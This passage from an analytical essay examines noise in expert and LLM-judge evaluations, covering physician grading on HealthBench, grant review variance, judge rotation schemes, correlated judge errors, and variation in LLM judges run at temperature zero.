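Without repeats, the 0.106 can't be divided into stable pattern noise and occasion noise, but one of Borgohain and Mariathas's results gives a partial estimate of the stable part. When they added a term for physicians reacting differently to particular criteria, it absorbed more than half of the criterion component and left the residual unchanged. Taken at face value, this means about 0.014 of the variance comes from physicians who are consistently strict on some criteria and lenient on others. This stable pattern noise is detectable, as the judges' robbery premiums were, because each physician applied the same criterion to many responses. It accounts for about an eighth of the 0.106, and physicians may have other stable reactions that this term misses.

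Borgohain and Mariathas guess that occasion noise could be 20 to 40 percent of the residual, based on a figure from pathology. When pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. I don't put much weight on their guess, because if physicians reversed 47 percent of their HealthBench grades, occasion noise² would be about 0.235, more than twice the total disagreement to be explained.

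The wider clinical literature doesn't settle the question either. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of noise in doctors' decisions and found fourteen. None used the concept of noise, so the reviewers applied the labels themselves, identifying level noise in eight studies, pattern noise in seven, and system noise in four. Within pattern noise, they identified stable pattern noise in five studies and occasion noise in three.

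This review counts the studies in which pattern noise and level noise appeared but doesn't compare their sizes, so it can't support the claim for which Borgohain and Mariathas cite it, that pattern noise usually exceeds level noise. Level noise appeared in more of the studies. Some of the review's labels are also doubtful. In one study labelled as stable pattern noise, some physicians ordered many interventions and others ordered few, regardless of the case, which is level noise by the definition in *Noise*. *The management of bias and noise in public sector decision-making* (2024), which reports experiments with 2,647 doctors, also misuses a label, calling differing choices on the same clinical case "level noise" when they are system noise.

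The most useful of the fourteen studies is a survey by Rutkow and colleagues, who asked surgeons about the same written cases more than once. Between 20 and 29 percent of the answers changed in eight of the nineteen cases, and fewer than 10 percent changed in only two. Dlugos and colleagues report the results in bands. If we treat the answers as yes or no and use the middle of each band, the average reversal rate is about 22 percent and occasion noise² is about 0.11. The bands for agreement between surgeons give a system noise² of about 0.16.

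So perhaps two-thirds of the disagreement between surgeons came from individual surgeons' inconsistency. The bands are wide, so the share could be only half, and some surgeons may have had good reasons to change their minds. Still, this is much more than in the sentencing survey, which tested judges in a single sitting and found that inconsistency within judges was at most 36 percent of system noise².

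### Similar patients instead of repeats

In ordinary practice, a doctor doesn't face the same decision twice under identical conditions. One way to estimate a doctor's consistency is to find pairs of similar patients who saw that doctor and count how often the doctor treated them differently. Benani, Meneton and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying intra-physician variability in clinical decision making*, tested seven versions of this method, plus a regression method, on simulated statin prescriptions. Because they simulated the physicians, they knew exactly how consistent each one was.

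The main simulation has 10,000 patients, each described by nine measurements such as age and blood pressure. The most consistent of the twenty physicians prescribe to every patient who meets a risk threshold and to nobody else, so their true rate of inconsistency is zero. Under four of the matching methods, these physicians still appeared to make different decisions in 21 to 24 percent of pairs. The most accurate method for this group, which gives more weight to the measurements that best predict prescriptions, still gave a rate of 11 percent.

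This happens because two similar patients can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. As in HealthBench, real differences between cases appear as noise.

Real records are even harder to analyze, because the doctor may be responding to something the analyst can't see, like a patient's fear of side effects. Benani and colleagues say that prescriptions alone can't separate this from true inconsistency. Matching might still identify the least consistent doctors, even if the rates are wrong. All eight methods did this well when the physicians formed five distinct groups, with rank correlations of at least 0.89 with the truth. When consistency varied smoothly across physicians, as it presumably does in practice, the correlations of the methods they retested fell to between 0.28 and 0.68.

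### Differences in skill

Even a perfect measure of disagreement doesn't explain why physicians disagree. One physician may fail more responses than another because of higher standards or because of less accurate judgment. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to separate these explanations for radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

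Chan and colleagues studied hospitals where patients reach radiologists more or less at random. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases of it. If they differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases, so they must also differ in skill. In the fitted model, radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose it more often. Differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

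A radiologist who seems too quick to diagnose disease may be compensating for weaker skill at reading scans, so level noise may partly reflect differences in skill. Requiring that radiologist to use the same threshold as everyone else could lead to more missed cases. According to the model, training that improves skill works better than a uniform guideline.

Chan and colleagues could do this only because some missed cases of pneumonia were discovered later. HealthBench has no such later outcome, so a physician who marks unusually many responses as failing may be too strict, or may be noticing errors that colleagues overlook.

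### A share of disagreement is not a share of scores

Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement has little to do with who the judges are, and *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for grant reviewers. The study covers 89,284 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders and attributes only 3.1 percent of the variance to stable differences between reviewers, close to the 2.4 percent in HealthBench.

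The two percentages measure different things. Hesselberg and colleagues took the absolute difference between each reviewer's score and the average score for that application, then split the variance of those differences rather than of the scores themselves. The 3.1 percent is therefore a share of the variance in disagreement.

A low reviewer share of disagreement can't rule out large differences in severity. Suppose half of all reviewers always score one point too high, the other half always score one point too low, and a funder pairs them at random. All the disagreement is then level noise. Both reviewers are one point from their pair's average if the pair is mixed, and zero points from it if the pair is matched. Because these distances depend entirely on the pairing, every reviewer has about the same average distance, and the reviewer share is close to zero.

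Hesselberg and colleagues have better evidence that differences in reviewers' strictness mattered little. When they adjusted each reviewer's scores to remove general strictness or leniency, the average distance fell by only about 1.5 percent, or roughly 3 percent on the squared scale. This may underestimate the effect of strictness, because reviewers saw different applications and the adjustment treats a reviewer who happened to get strong ones as lenient.

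They also report the share of score variance that comes from the applications, which a noise audit needs. For a single review, that share was between 0.18 and 0.29, so a funder would need to average roughly eight to fourteen reviews to reach the 0.75 standard. The Foundation Dam had the lowest share, 0.18, even though it also had the smallest average disagreement. Its scores were bunched together, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications.

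Judges' severity can matter more in other settings. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) split the variance in 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers on a website where experts recommend published work. Their model does include a term for the paper, and they attribute 26 percent of the variance to the judges' severity and 18 percent to the papers.

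The table reports these results as shares of the variance in scores so that they can be compared. The sentencing row uses the corrected components from the previous section.

| Judgments | Case | Judge's severity | Pattern and occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison terms, US federal judges | 46% | 19% | 35% |
| HealthBench grades, physicians | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| Grant applications, Norwegian reviewers | 18–29% | not separated | not separated |
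| Biomedical papers, expert recommenders | 18% | 26% | 56% |

The estimate in the last row is the least certain. The experts chose which papers to rate, so an expert who recommends only outstanding work looks lenient. Papers also averaged only about 1.2 ratings each, which leaves little overlap between judges for separating differences among papers from differences among judges. When Ward and colleagues kept only papers with at least two judges who had each rated at least two papers, the share of variation due to severity fell.

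They also fitted a more detailed model, in which 49.5 percent of the variance comes from judges giving different weights to features of the papers, such as novelty. But the judges tagged these features themselves while rating. If a judge tags a paper as a new finding because they are impressed by it, the tag is partly an opinion about the paper, and the model isn't comparing reactions to a shared set of facts.

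### Is the disagreement unwanted?

The analysis so far has treated disagreement between physicians as noise. Doherty and colleagues' objection about honest disagreement seems especially strong in medicine, because the evidence on many treatments is unsettled.

HealthBench allows a partial test of whether honest differences of medical opinion caused most of the disagreement between physicians. Physicians had separately labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Prompts with reducible uncertainty lacked information that the user could have supplied, or had ambiguous wording. Prompts with irreducible uncertainty involved only questions on which medicine has no clear answer. If differences of opinion were the main cause, physicians should have disagreed more often on the prompts with irreducible uncertainty.

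They didn't. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information multiplied the odds of a split among physicians by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians who all know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good response should say so. But if a user doesn't mention their age or how long they have had a fever, each physician has to guess, and they may guess differently.

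Borgohain and Mariathas downplay this result because the labels explain only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement, and they conclude that much of the limit on agreement is structural. I think this understates it. Whether two physicians split on a particular case is partly luck, so even a large difference in rates explains little of the variance. The number of splits is a more telling measure. If the 3,420 cases with reducible uncertainty had split at 13.2 percent, the rate for cases with none, there would have been about 510 fewer splits out of roughly 1,640, a drop of almost a third.

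That assumes the missing information caused the extra disagreement, which the comparison can't prove. The prompts may differ in other ways, including the criteria physicians had to apply. Researchers could test this by filling in the missing details in some of the prompts and having physicians grade the responses again.

The grant reviews offer more support for the idea that disagreement can be legitimate. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 percent more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their expertise than among general panel members, though they had expected less. Experts may see more real problems to argue about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed about 6 percent less.

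Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful, but they argue that thoughtful reviews don't justify a decision that a different set of reviewers would reverse, because the applicant's result then depends on which reviewers were chosen. This seems right for funding decisions, and it also applies to a benchmark score that would change with a different pair of physicians. The evaluator still has reason to keep the disagreement, because a 50–50 split among careful physicians is information about the response that a single label would hide.

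### When more than one grade is reasonable

Another possibility is that the physicians don't really disagree. A physician may think that "met" and "not met" are both defensible, and pick one because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* names this condition "rating indeterminacy". An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), explains how it distorts the data.

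Guerdan and colleagues separate three steps that produce a grade. A rater starts with the set of answers they would accept after careful thought. Lapses of attention may then change that set. If the set contains more than one answer, the rater has to choose one. Only differences in the first step reflect real differences in how raters understand the case, but a forced choice records only the answer chosen.

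Suppose 70 percent of physicians grade a response as "met" and 30 percent as "not met". They may all be sure of their answers, or they may all think either answer is fine and lean towards "met" when forced to choose. In both situations, two physicians disagree 42 percent of the time, and no amount of further yes/no grading can tell the situations apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices identify what raters really think only if there is a separate option for each set of acceptable answers. On a yes/no question, adding "maybe" is enough, as long as raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable.

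This also affects the choice of an LLM judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges of toxicity on online comments that people had already rated. They couldn't tell from the ratings how many people who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the five at deciding which comments to block. If 30 percent would have, Mistral Small was best and matched the human decision on 84 percent of comments. The usual method, which picks the judge that most often agrees with the majority label, still chose Claude, which matched on only 55 percent. Their headline figure, that the chosen judge performs 34 percent worse than the best available, comes from this comparison.

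The 30 percent is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for these comments. HealthBench has the same gap, as its form offered only "met" and "not met". Some of the 0.106 attributed to pattern and occasion noise may come from physicians who would have ticked both boxes if allowed.

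## Judges taking turns on chat and therapy conversations

Most HealthBench cases had only two graders. Zhu and colleagues instead had every LLM judge on a panel score every response on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories of general chat, and MindEval simulates therapy sessions. Only MindEval comes close to a safety test, since a bad reply can harm a distressed patient.

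The panel had five judges: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were also the five models being tested, so each judge graded its own answers as well as the other models'. On MT-Bench, each tested model answered each question ten times, and all five judges scored every conversation from 1 to 10, giving 4,000 scores per tested model. MindEval had 50 scenarios, and the degrees of freedom in the published tests imply five sessions for each.

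### Scenario, generation, judge and residual

Zhu and colleagues split the scores separately for each tested model. The scenario component reflects how much harder some questions are for that model than others. The generation component reflects how its answers to the same question differ in quality. (The two together are the case effects.) The judge component is level noise, and the residual is everything else. These are the variances of a single MT-Bench score for three of the tested models:

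| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7.13 | 7.87 | 8.72 |
| Scenario | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 |
| Generation | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 |

The residual is another name for pattern noise. It combines judge-by-case effects and occasion noise, which can't be separated because each judge scored each conversation only once. Zhu and colleagues could still have estimated how judges react to particular questions, since each question had ten answers. They left this out because it would complicate the formulas without changing which design is best.

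So for a single score, pattern noise is larger than level noise for all three models. The therapy sessions in MindEval look different. Their components can be partly worked out from the F-statistics, which compare the differences between judges' averages with the residual. With N conversations and K judges, the ratio of the judge component to the residual is (F − 1)(K − 1)/(NK). This formula reproduces the MT-Bench ratios in the table above.

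| Tested model | Judge/residual, MT-Bench | Judge/residual, MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.64 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 2.5 |

On therapy sessions, level noise is the larger part for four of the five models, whereas the same panel had mostly pattern noise on general chat. The federal judges' split between level and pattern noise similarly changed between prison terms and fines. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a panel's noise on general chat will match its noise on a safety test.

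The judge component also includes any favouritism towards the tested model, as well as severity, because Zhu and colleagues estimated it separately for each model. A single judge's offset can differ by up to about 1.7 points between tested models. As a judge, GPT-5.2 scored itself 2.57 points above Qwen, while Qwen scored itself 0.11 points above GPT-5.2.

### Where the 94 percent comes from

By default, MT-Bench uses 80 questions, one answer to each, and one judge. Zhu and colleagues found that in this setting the choice of judge accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance of a model's average score. This seems to conflict with the residuals in the first table and with the results for the federal judges and the physicians, who also had more pattern noise than level noise.

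There is no conflict, because the 94 percent describes an average and the other figures describe single judgments. For Qwen, the numbers are:

| | Variance of one score | Share | Variance of the 80-question average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.530 | 36% | 0.019 | 2% |
| Generation | 0.266 | 6% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Judge | 0.947 | 22% | 0.947 | 96% |
| Residual | 1.486 | 35% | 0.019 | 2% |

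Averaging divides every variance except the judge's by 80, as in the earlier formula for an average score. Pattern noise would matter as much as level noise in this average only if its variance were 80 times that of level noise.

So the judge's share depends heavily on the length of the test. With the same judges and the same model, it is 22 percent for one question, 74 percent for ten, 96 percent for 80 and 99.7 percent for a thousand. In the same data, judge-by-case effects can dominate single scores while judge offsets dominate a benchmark average.

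The 94 percent figure also applies only if someone picks one of the five judges at random. An evaluator who always uses the same judge will never see this variance, but will get the same unknown error every time.

Collecting more answers from the tested models doesn't make a single judge agree with the full panel more often. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one judge at random and checked whether it ranked the same model first as the panel did. On MT-Bench, the drawn judge disagreed with the panel about half the time, whether it scored five answers per question or fifty. On MindEval, it disagreed about a fifth of the time, because only one of the five judges (Qwen, the weakest) ranked a different model first.

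### Are LLM judges a sample?

Zhu and colleagues treat the judges as fixed because a judge's tendencies persist, which seems to be the wrong reason. Persistence rules out occasion noise as the explanation for an offset, but it doesn't make these five judges the only ones of interest. Similarly, a survey of people's heights treats the people it measures as a sample, even though their heights persist.

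One reason to treat judges as random is that most readers of a safety score want to generalise beyond the judges in the study. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats raters as random for the same reason.

But evaluators don't choose judges at random. Zhu and colleagues' panel ranges from a small open-weight model to much stronger models from several companies, which probably raises the judge variance. Anand argues that a reliability figure is undetermined until the evaluator says which judges would have been acceptable. Even results for Anand's six current models don't show how well a benchmark will work once other judges replace them.

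Even if the evaluator names a population of judges, such as current models that a careful evaluator would accept, a small panel gives a very imprecise estimate of how much judge effects vary across that population. If judge effects are normally distributed and the panel has k judges, then (k − 1) times the estimated variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three judges, the middle 95 percent of that distribution runs from 0.0506 to 7.38. Dividing 2 by each of these gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true variance of 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate.

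| Judges in the panel | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 9 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

With only three judges, the true standard deviation of the judge effects could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Adding questions or repeats doesn't narrow this range, because it only measures the same three judges more precisely.

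Five judges give a better estimate of the spread among judges, but still an imprecise one. For Qwen's answers, the judges' offsets imply a population standard deviation of about 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.65 to 3.1, which is wide for a scale from 1 to 10.

With three judges, it is probably best to publish each judge's average and leave out the estimated variance across the wider population of judges. The averages are a sound description of those three judges, but an error bar meant to cover a fourth would depend almost entirely on the assumption that judge effects are normally distributed.

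### Judges from the same developer

The intervals above also assume that judges are drawn independently, but judges that share a developer or training data may not be independent. Suppose a judge's offset has two parts, one shared by all of a developer's models and one of its own, each with variance 0.5. The average offset of five judges then has variance (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2 if they come from five developers, and 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 if they come from one. But the single-developer panel will look more consistent, because the shared part cancels when its judges are compared with each other. The evaluator would estimate a judge variance of 0.5, divide it by five, and report a variance of 0.1 for the panel average instead of 0.6.

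The extreme case is using the same model twice, as Anand's panel did with copies from two providers. The choice of provider produced only 1.4 to 5.0 percent as much disagreement as the choice between different current models, so the second copy added almost no information.

How much a shared developer matters beyond that is less clear. Some researchers measure it by how often judges make the same mistakes, measured against labels they treat as correct. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, then n judges are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops, reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 for nine judges.

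Strong judges from different companies can make errors that are as correlated as those of judges from one company. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared frontier judges on pairs of responses with known preferences. On a general set of pairs, the errors of judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation among a GPT, a Claude and a Grok judge was 0.60, which made the three equivalent to about 1.37 independent judges. By the formula for this equivalent number, adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.60, or about 1.67.

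Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges on the safety pairs from 1.96 to 3.11, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 67 to 71 percent. Mixing stronger and weaker models may therefore increase independence more than mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues didn't find the cause of the correlated errors. Training three small models further on preferences made the judges' errors slightly less correlated, so that kind of training alone probably isn't the cause.

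These correlations differ from the correlation between judges' offsets in the example above, because two judges can make the same mistakes on the same hard cases and still differ in severity. Either kind of correlation makes a panel less independent than it looks.

A judge's developer also matters if judges favour answers from their own model family. This favouritism is hard to measure, because if all the judges prefer Llama's answers, the Llama judge will seem to favour its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that a common measure of favouritism correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. When they instead compared different judges on answers from the same family, judges from all four open-weight families still favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the judges on the panel changed 18.5 percent of pairwise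 outcomes, compared with a panel that balanced the families.

### Taking turns

If one judge's offset dominates the average, the obvious remedy is to use several judges. Having all five score everything costs five times as much. Zhu and colleagues' alternative, CyclicJudge, keeps the cost of a single judge:

1. Choose the five judges and number them.
2. Have the tested model answer each of the 80 questions once.
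3. Give questions 1, 6, 11 and so on to the first judge, questions 2, 7, 12 and so on to the second, and continue in this way until each judge has scored 16.
4. Average the 80 scores.

Each judge's offset now enters the average 16 times. The offsets are differences from the panel's average, so they add up to zero. If the tested model gives several answers to each question, the judges take turns on those answers instead.

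The components for Qwen show how much this gains over other ways of spending 80 judge calls.

| Use of 80 calls | Variance from judge offsets | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores 80 questions | 0.947 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| All five judges score the same 16 questions | 0 | 0.131 | 0.36 |
| A random judge for each of 80 questions | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.23 |
| Judges take turns on 80 questions | 0 | 0.041 | 0.20 |

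Taking turns is the best of the four methods, but nearly all of the gain comes from dividing the questions among several judges. Picking a judge at random for each question reduces the standard error from 0.99, when one judge scores everything, to 0.23.

Zhu and colleagues report a larger advantage over random assignment. With five answers per question, they found that having judges take turns cut the variance by about 30 to 35 percent. That figure leaves out the variation between questions, which is the same for every method. Including it shrinks the reduction for Qwen to about 9 percent. Leaving it out is reasonable if only these 80 questions matter, but less so if they are meant to represent chat in general.

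The method cancels each judge's average offset, as described in an appendix, but any bias that the whole panel shares remains after a complete rotation. The abstract's claim that the method "eliminates bias precisely" is therefore too broad.

The choice of panel also adds uncertainty, which taking turns does not reduce. If the five judges are a sample, the spread of their offsets for Qwen implies that this choice gives the average a standard error of about 0.49. Combining that with the 0.20 in the table gives 0.53. The standard error is therefore 0.20 for claims about this panel and 0.53 for claims about panels like it.

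Zhu and colleagues' ranking test has the same limit. With fifty answers per question on MT-Bench, having judges take turns produced a different winner than the full panel did in only 0.2 percent of trials, against 6.7 percent for random assignment. But the test counts whichever model the panel's full data put first as the correct winner, so it shows only that rotation is an efficient way to recover the panel's choice.

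The method cancels more of the differences between judges than is claimed in the appendix. When judges take turns scoring several answers to the same question, a full cycle includes every judge's reaction to that question, so those reactions average out to the panel's average. They remain as noise if each question has only one answer.

Having judges take turns keeps differences in their harshness from skewing the average score, but each individual score still depends on which judge gave it. An evaluator who selects every response that scored above 7 for harm would partly be selecting responses that went to harsh judges. If five judges take turns in a fixed order and every fifth prompt is about self-harm, one judge will score all of those prompts, so it is safer to shuffle the prompts first.

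In a rotation, only one judge scores each response, so the scores don't show how much the judges would disagree about it. An evaluator could first have every judge score a smaller set to measure that disagreement, then have them take turns on the rest.

### When the tested model answers again

A tested model's score can also change because the model gives a different answer when asked again. Two benchmarks outside safety show how this variation compares with the noise from judges, though each measured only part of it.

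*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks from German public administration, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. It held the responses fixed and compared two kinds of judge noise. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini scored the same 200 responses per task ten times. In the other, three judges from different developers each scored 200 responses.

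Scores for faithfulness to the source had a standard deviation of 0.043 between runs of one judge and 0.100 between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. For noise sensitivity, the standard deviations were 0.054 and 0.221. The spread between judges is about two to four times the spread within one judge. Dalerci and colleagues call this a ratio of variances, but their figures are standard deviations, and the ratio of variances is about five to seventeen. They reran only one of the three judges, so the other two may vary more or less between runs.

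The judges differed partly in severity. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90 percent of the responses because it required the source to state a causal link outright, while Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. A difference in severity alone would not change how the judges ranked the responses, but their agreement on rankings (0.55) was barely higher than on scores (0.51), so there must also be a good deal of pattern noise.

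*Office Comprehension Benchmark* collected three sets of answers from each tested system and had the same three-judge panel grade each set three times. A system's score had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points across sets of answers, and 0.15 to 0.18 points across repeated gradings of the same answers. (This paper also lists standard deviations in columns headed "Var".) It concludes that money is better spent on new answers than on rerunning the judges.

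That advice about reruns is sound, but it doesn't mean that judges matter less than responses. The same three judges did every grading, so the "judge noise" here is only occasion noise, averaged over 5,414 yes/no verdicts per grading. The judges passed 41.7, 53.6 and 63.5 percent of the claims they checked. Replacing them with three judges as strict as the strictest would change the scores far more than any rerun. The comparison is also imprecise, because three sets of answers, like three judges, are too few to estimate a variance well. The true response variance could be anywhere from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate.

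In MT-Bench, too, the generation component is smaller than the judge component for all three models in the first table. It is even smaller relative to the scenario component, so Zhu and colleagues recommend asking as many different questions as possible, once each, before collecting second answers.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to find the opposite. Wang's model, which has no judge, splits the variation in a benchmark result into prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, its standard error was about twice that of data noise.

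The two results differ because Zhu and colleagues look at one model's average, while Wang looks at the difference between two models on the same questions. A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference, but the variation between answers remains because each model's answers vary independently of the other's. Extra answers can therefore be very useful when comparing two models on a fixed set of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 12 percentage points for a simple test to detect the difference. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

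A safety evaluator has another reason to collect several answers to the same prompt, because the test should also measure how much the answers vary. A model that gives dangerous instructions in one out of ten answers to a prompt will look safe in 90 percent of single-answer tests on that prompt, even with a perfect judge.

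## The same LLM judge run ten times at temperature zero

Zhu and colleagues made only a single pass, so they could not separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Repeated runs are cheap with an LLM judge, but many evaluators skip them because they expect the same verdict every time. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental-health cases from HealthBench, lowered its judges' temperature from the usual 0.5 to 0 to get "deterministic, reproducible verdicts".

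### Temperature and greedy decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a number z for every token that could come next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of a token is proportional to

exp(z/T)

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, and z is 2 for "unsafe", 1 for "safe" and far lower for every other token. The judge writes "unsafe" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and more than 99.99 percent at 0.1. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest z, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the same input should produce the same output if the z values are the same each time.

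### Why a hosted judge can still vary

On a provider's servers, repeating the same computation doesn't always produce the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

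The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks highest when two are nearly tied. A judge that writes out its reasoning generates hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and one different token early on can change the rest of the text.

Researchers also suspect two other mechanisms. Many large models are divided into expert subnetworks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The routing may depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers spread requests over different generations of hardware, which may round numbers differently.

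*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab that isolated the effect of batching in one large open-weight model. A thousand runs at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. When the test used code whose results don't depend on the batch, all thousand outputs were identical. *GYROval* reports that such fixes reduce a server's throughput by about a third. The studies of LLM judges below used hosted models, whose batches, routing and hardware customers can't see, so all three mechanisms remain suspected causes for those judges.

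### Four judges, ten runs each

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much variation remains at temperature zero. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet. All four ran on Google's cloud platform, which reported the same version of each judge throughout.

The study used three general benchmarks, none of which tests safety. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer and rates it a win, a loss or a tie. On MT-Bench, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10. Ten models answered every prompt once, and each judge evaluated those same answers ten times.

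Ten runs make 45 pairs. Ayyagari defines a case's flip rate as the share of those pairs in which the two verdicts differ, then averages the rates over cases. A case with seven wins and three losses has 7 × 3 = 21 differing pairs, so its flip rate is 21/45, or 47 percent.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard cases that ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 12.5% |
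| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 9% |

This definition counts pairs of runs, so it converts to occasion variance by the rule for yes/no verdicts, adjusted for ties. Occasion variance is half the average squared difference between two runs. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the squared difference is 1 for a change between win and loss and 0.25 for a change to or from a tie. So Gemini's occasion variance on Arena-Hard is 0.025 if every flip was between a win and a loss, and 0.006 if every flip involved a tie. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the 0.11 estimated earlier for the surgeons who answered the same questions more than once, although the surgeons may have had harder cases.

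The noise is concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard cases. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, which is close to the rate for coin flips. A single occasion variance for the whole test is therefore too high for the first group and too low for the second.

We can infer little about Gemini in particular from the 40 percent figure. It was between 34 and 40 percent for all four judges, and Ayyagari shows that it would be about 41 percent if the cases whose verdicts changed between runs were spread evenly across splits from 1–9 to 9–1. The judges differed in how many cases had changing verdicts. That share also rises with the number of runs. A judge with a 5 percent chance of giving the other verdict in each run still has a 60 percent chance of giving the same verdict in all ten.

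### Close calls and output formats

Ayyagari uses the cases where the judge wavered as a proxy for close calls, which is circular because the cases were chosen because the judge wavered. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) avoids this by measuring closeness in a separate run. A date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared answers from two models on the 500 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. A rerun changed the outcome 43 percent of the time when the separate run had called a tie, and about 5 percent of the time when it had strongly favoured one model.

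Overall, two runs on the same day gave different outcomes on 21.2 percent of prompts, about four times Gemini's rate in Ayyagari's study. Yorke chose two models that were almost evenly matched, so many of the cases were close. Each outcome also combined two calls, one for each order of the answers.

The output format seems to matter even more. When GPT-4.1 returned only a label instead of reasoning first, the rate fell from 21.2 to 5.6 percent. A shorter output gives small differences less room to grow. But Yorke's label-only prompt also left out several other instructions, and the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent with it, so GPT-4.1 was in effect a different judge under that prompt.

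Haiku's near-perfect consistency may also be partly due to the setup. When Haiku compared two Gemini models on 80 prompts in Ayyagari's earlier pilot, its flip rate was 2.9 percent, more than twenty times its rate in the main study. Gemini's flip rate as a judge fell by only about a quarter from the pilot to the main study. The pilot used different candidates and a freer output format, and either could explain Haiku's larger drop. Caching could also explain it, because Ayyagari didn't prevent the platform from returning stored answers. Caching would make all the flip rates too low, and if it affected Haiku more than the other judges, part of the fortyfold gap between judges would come from the platform.

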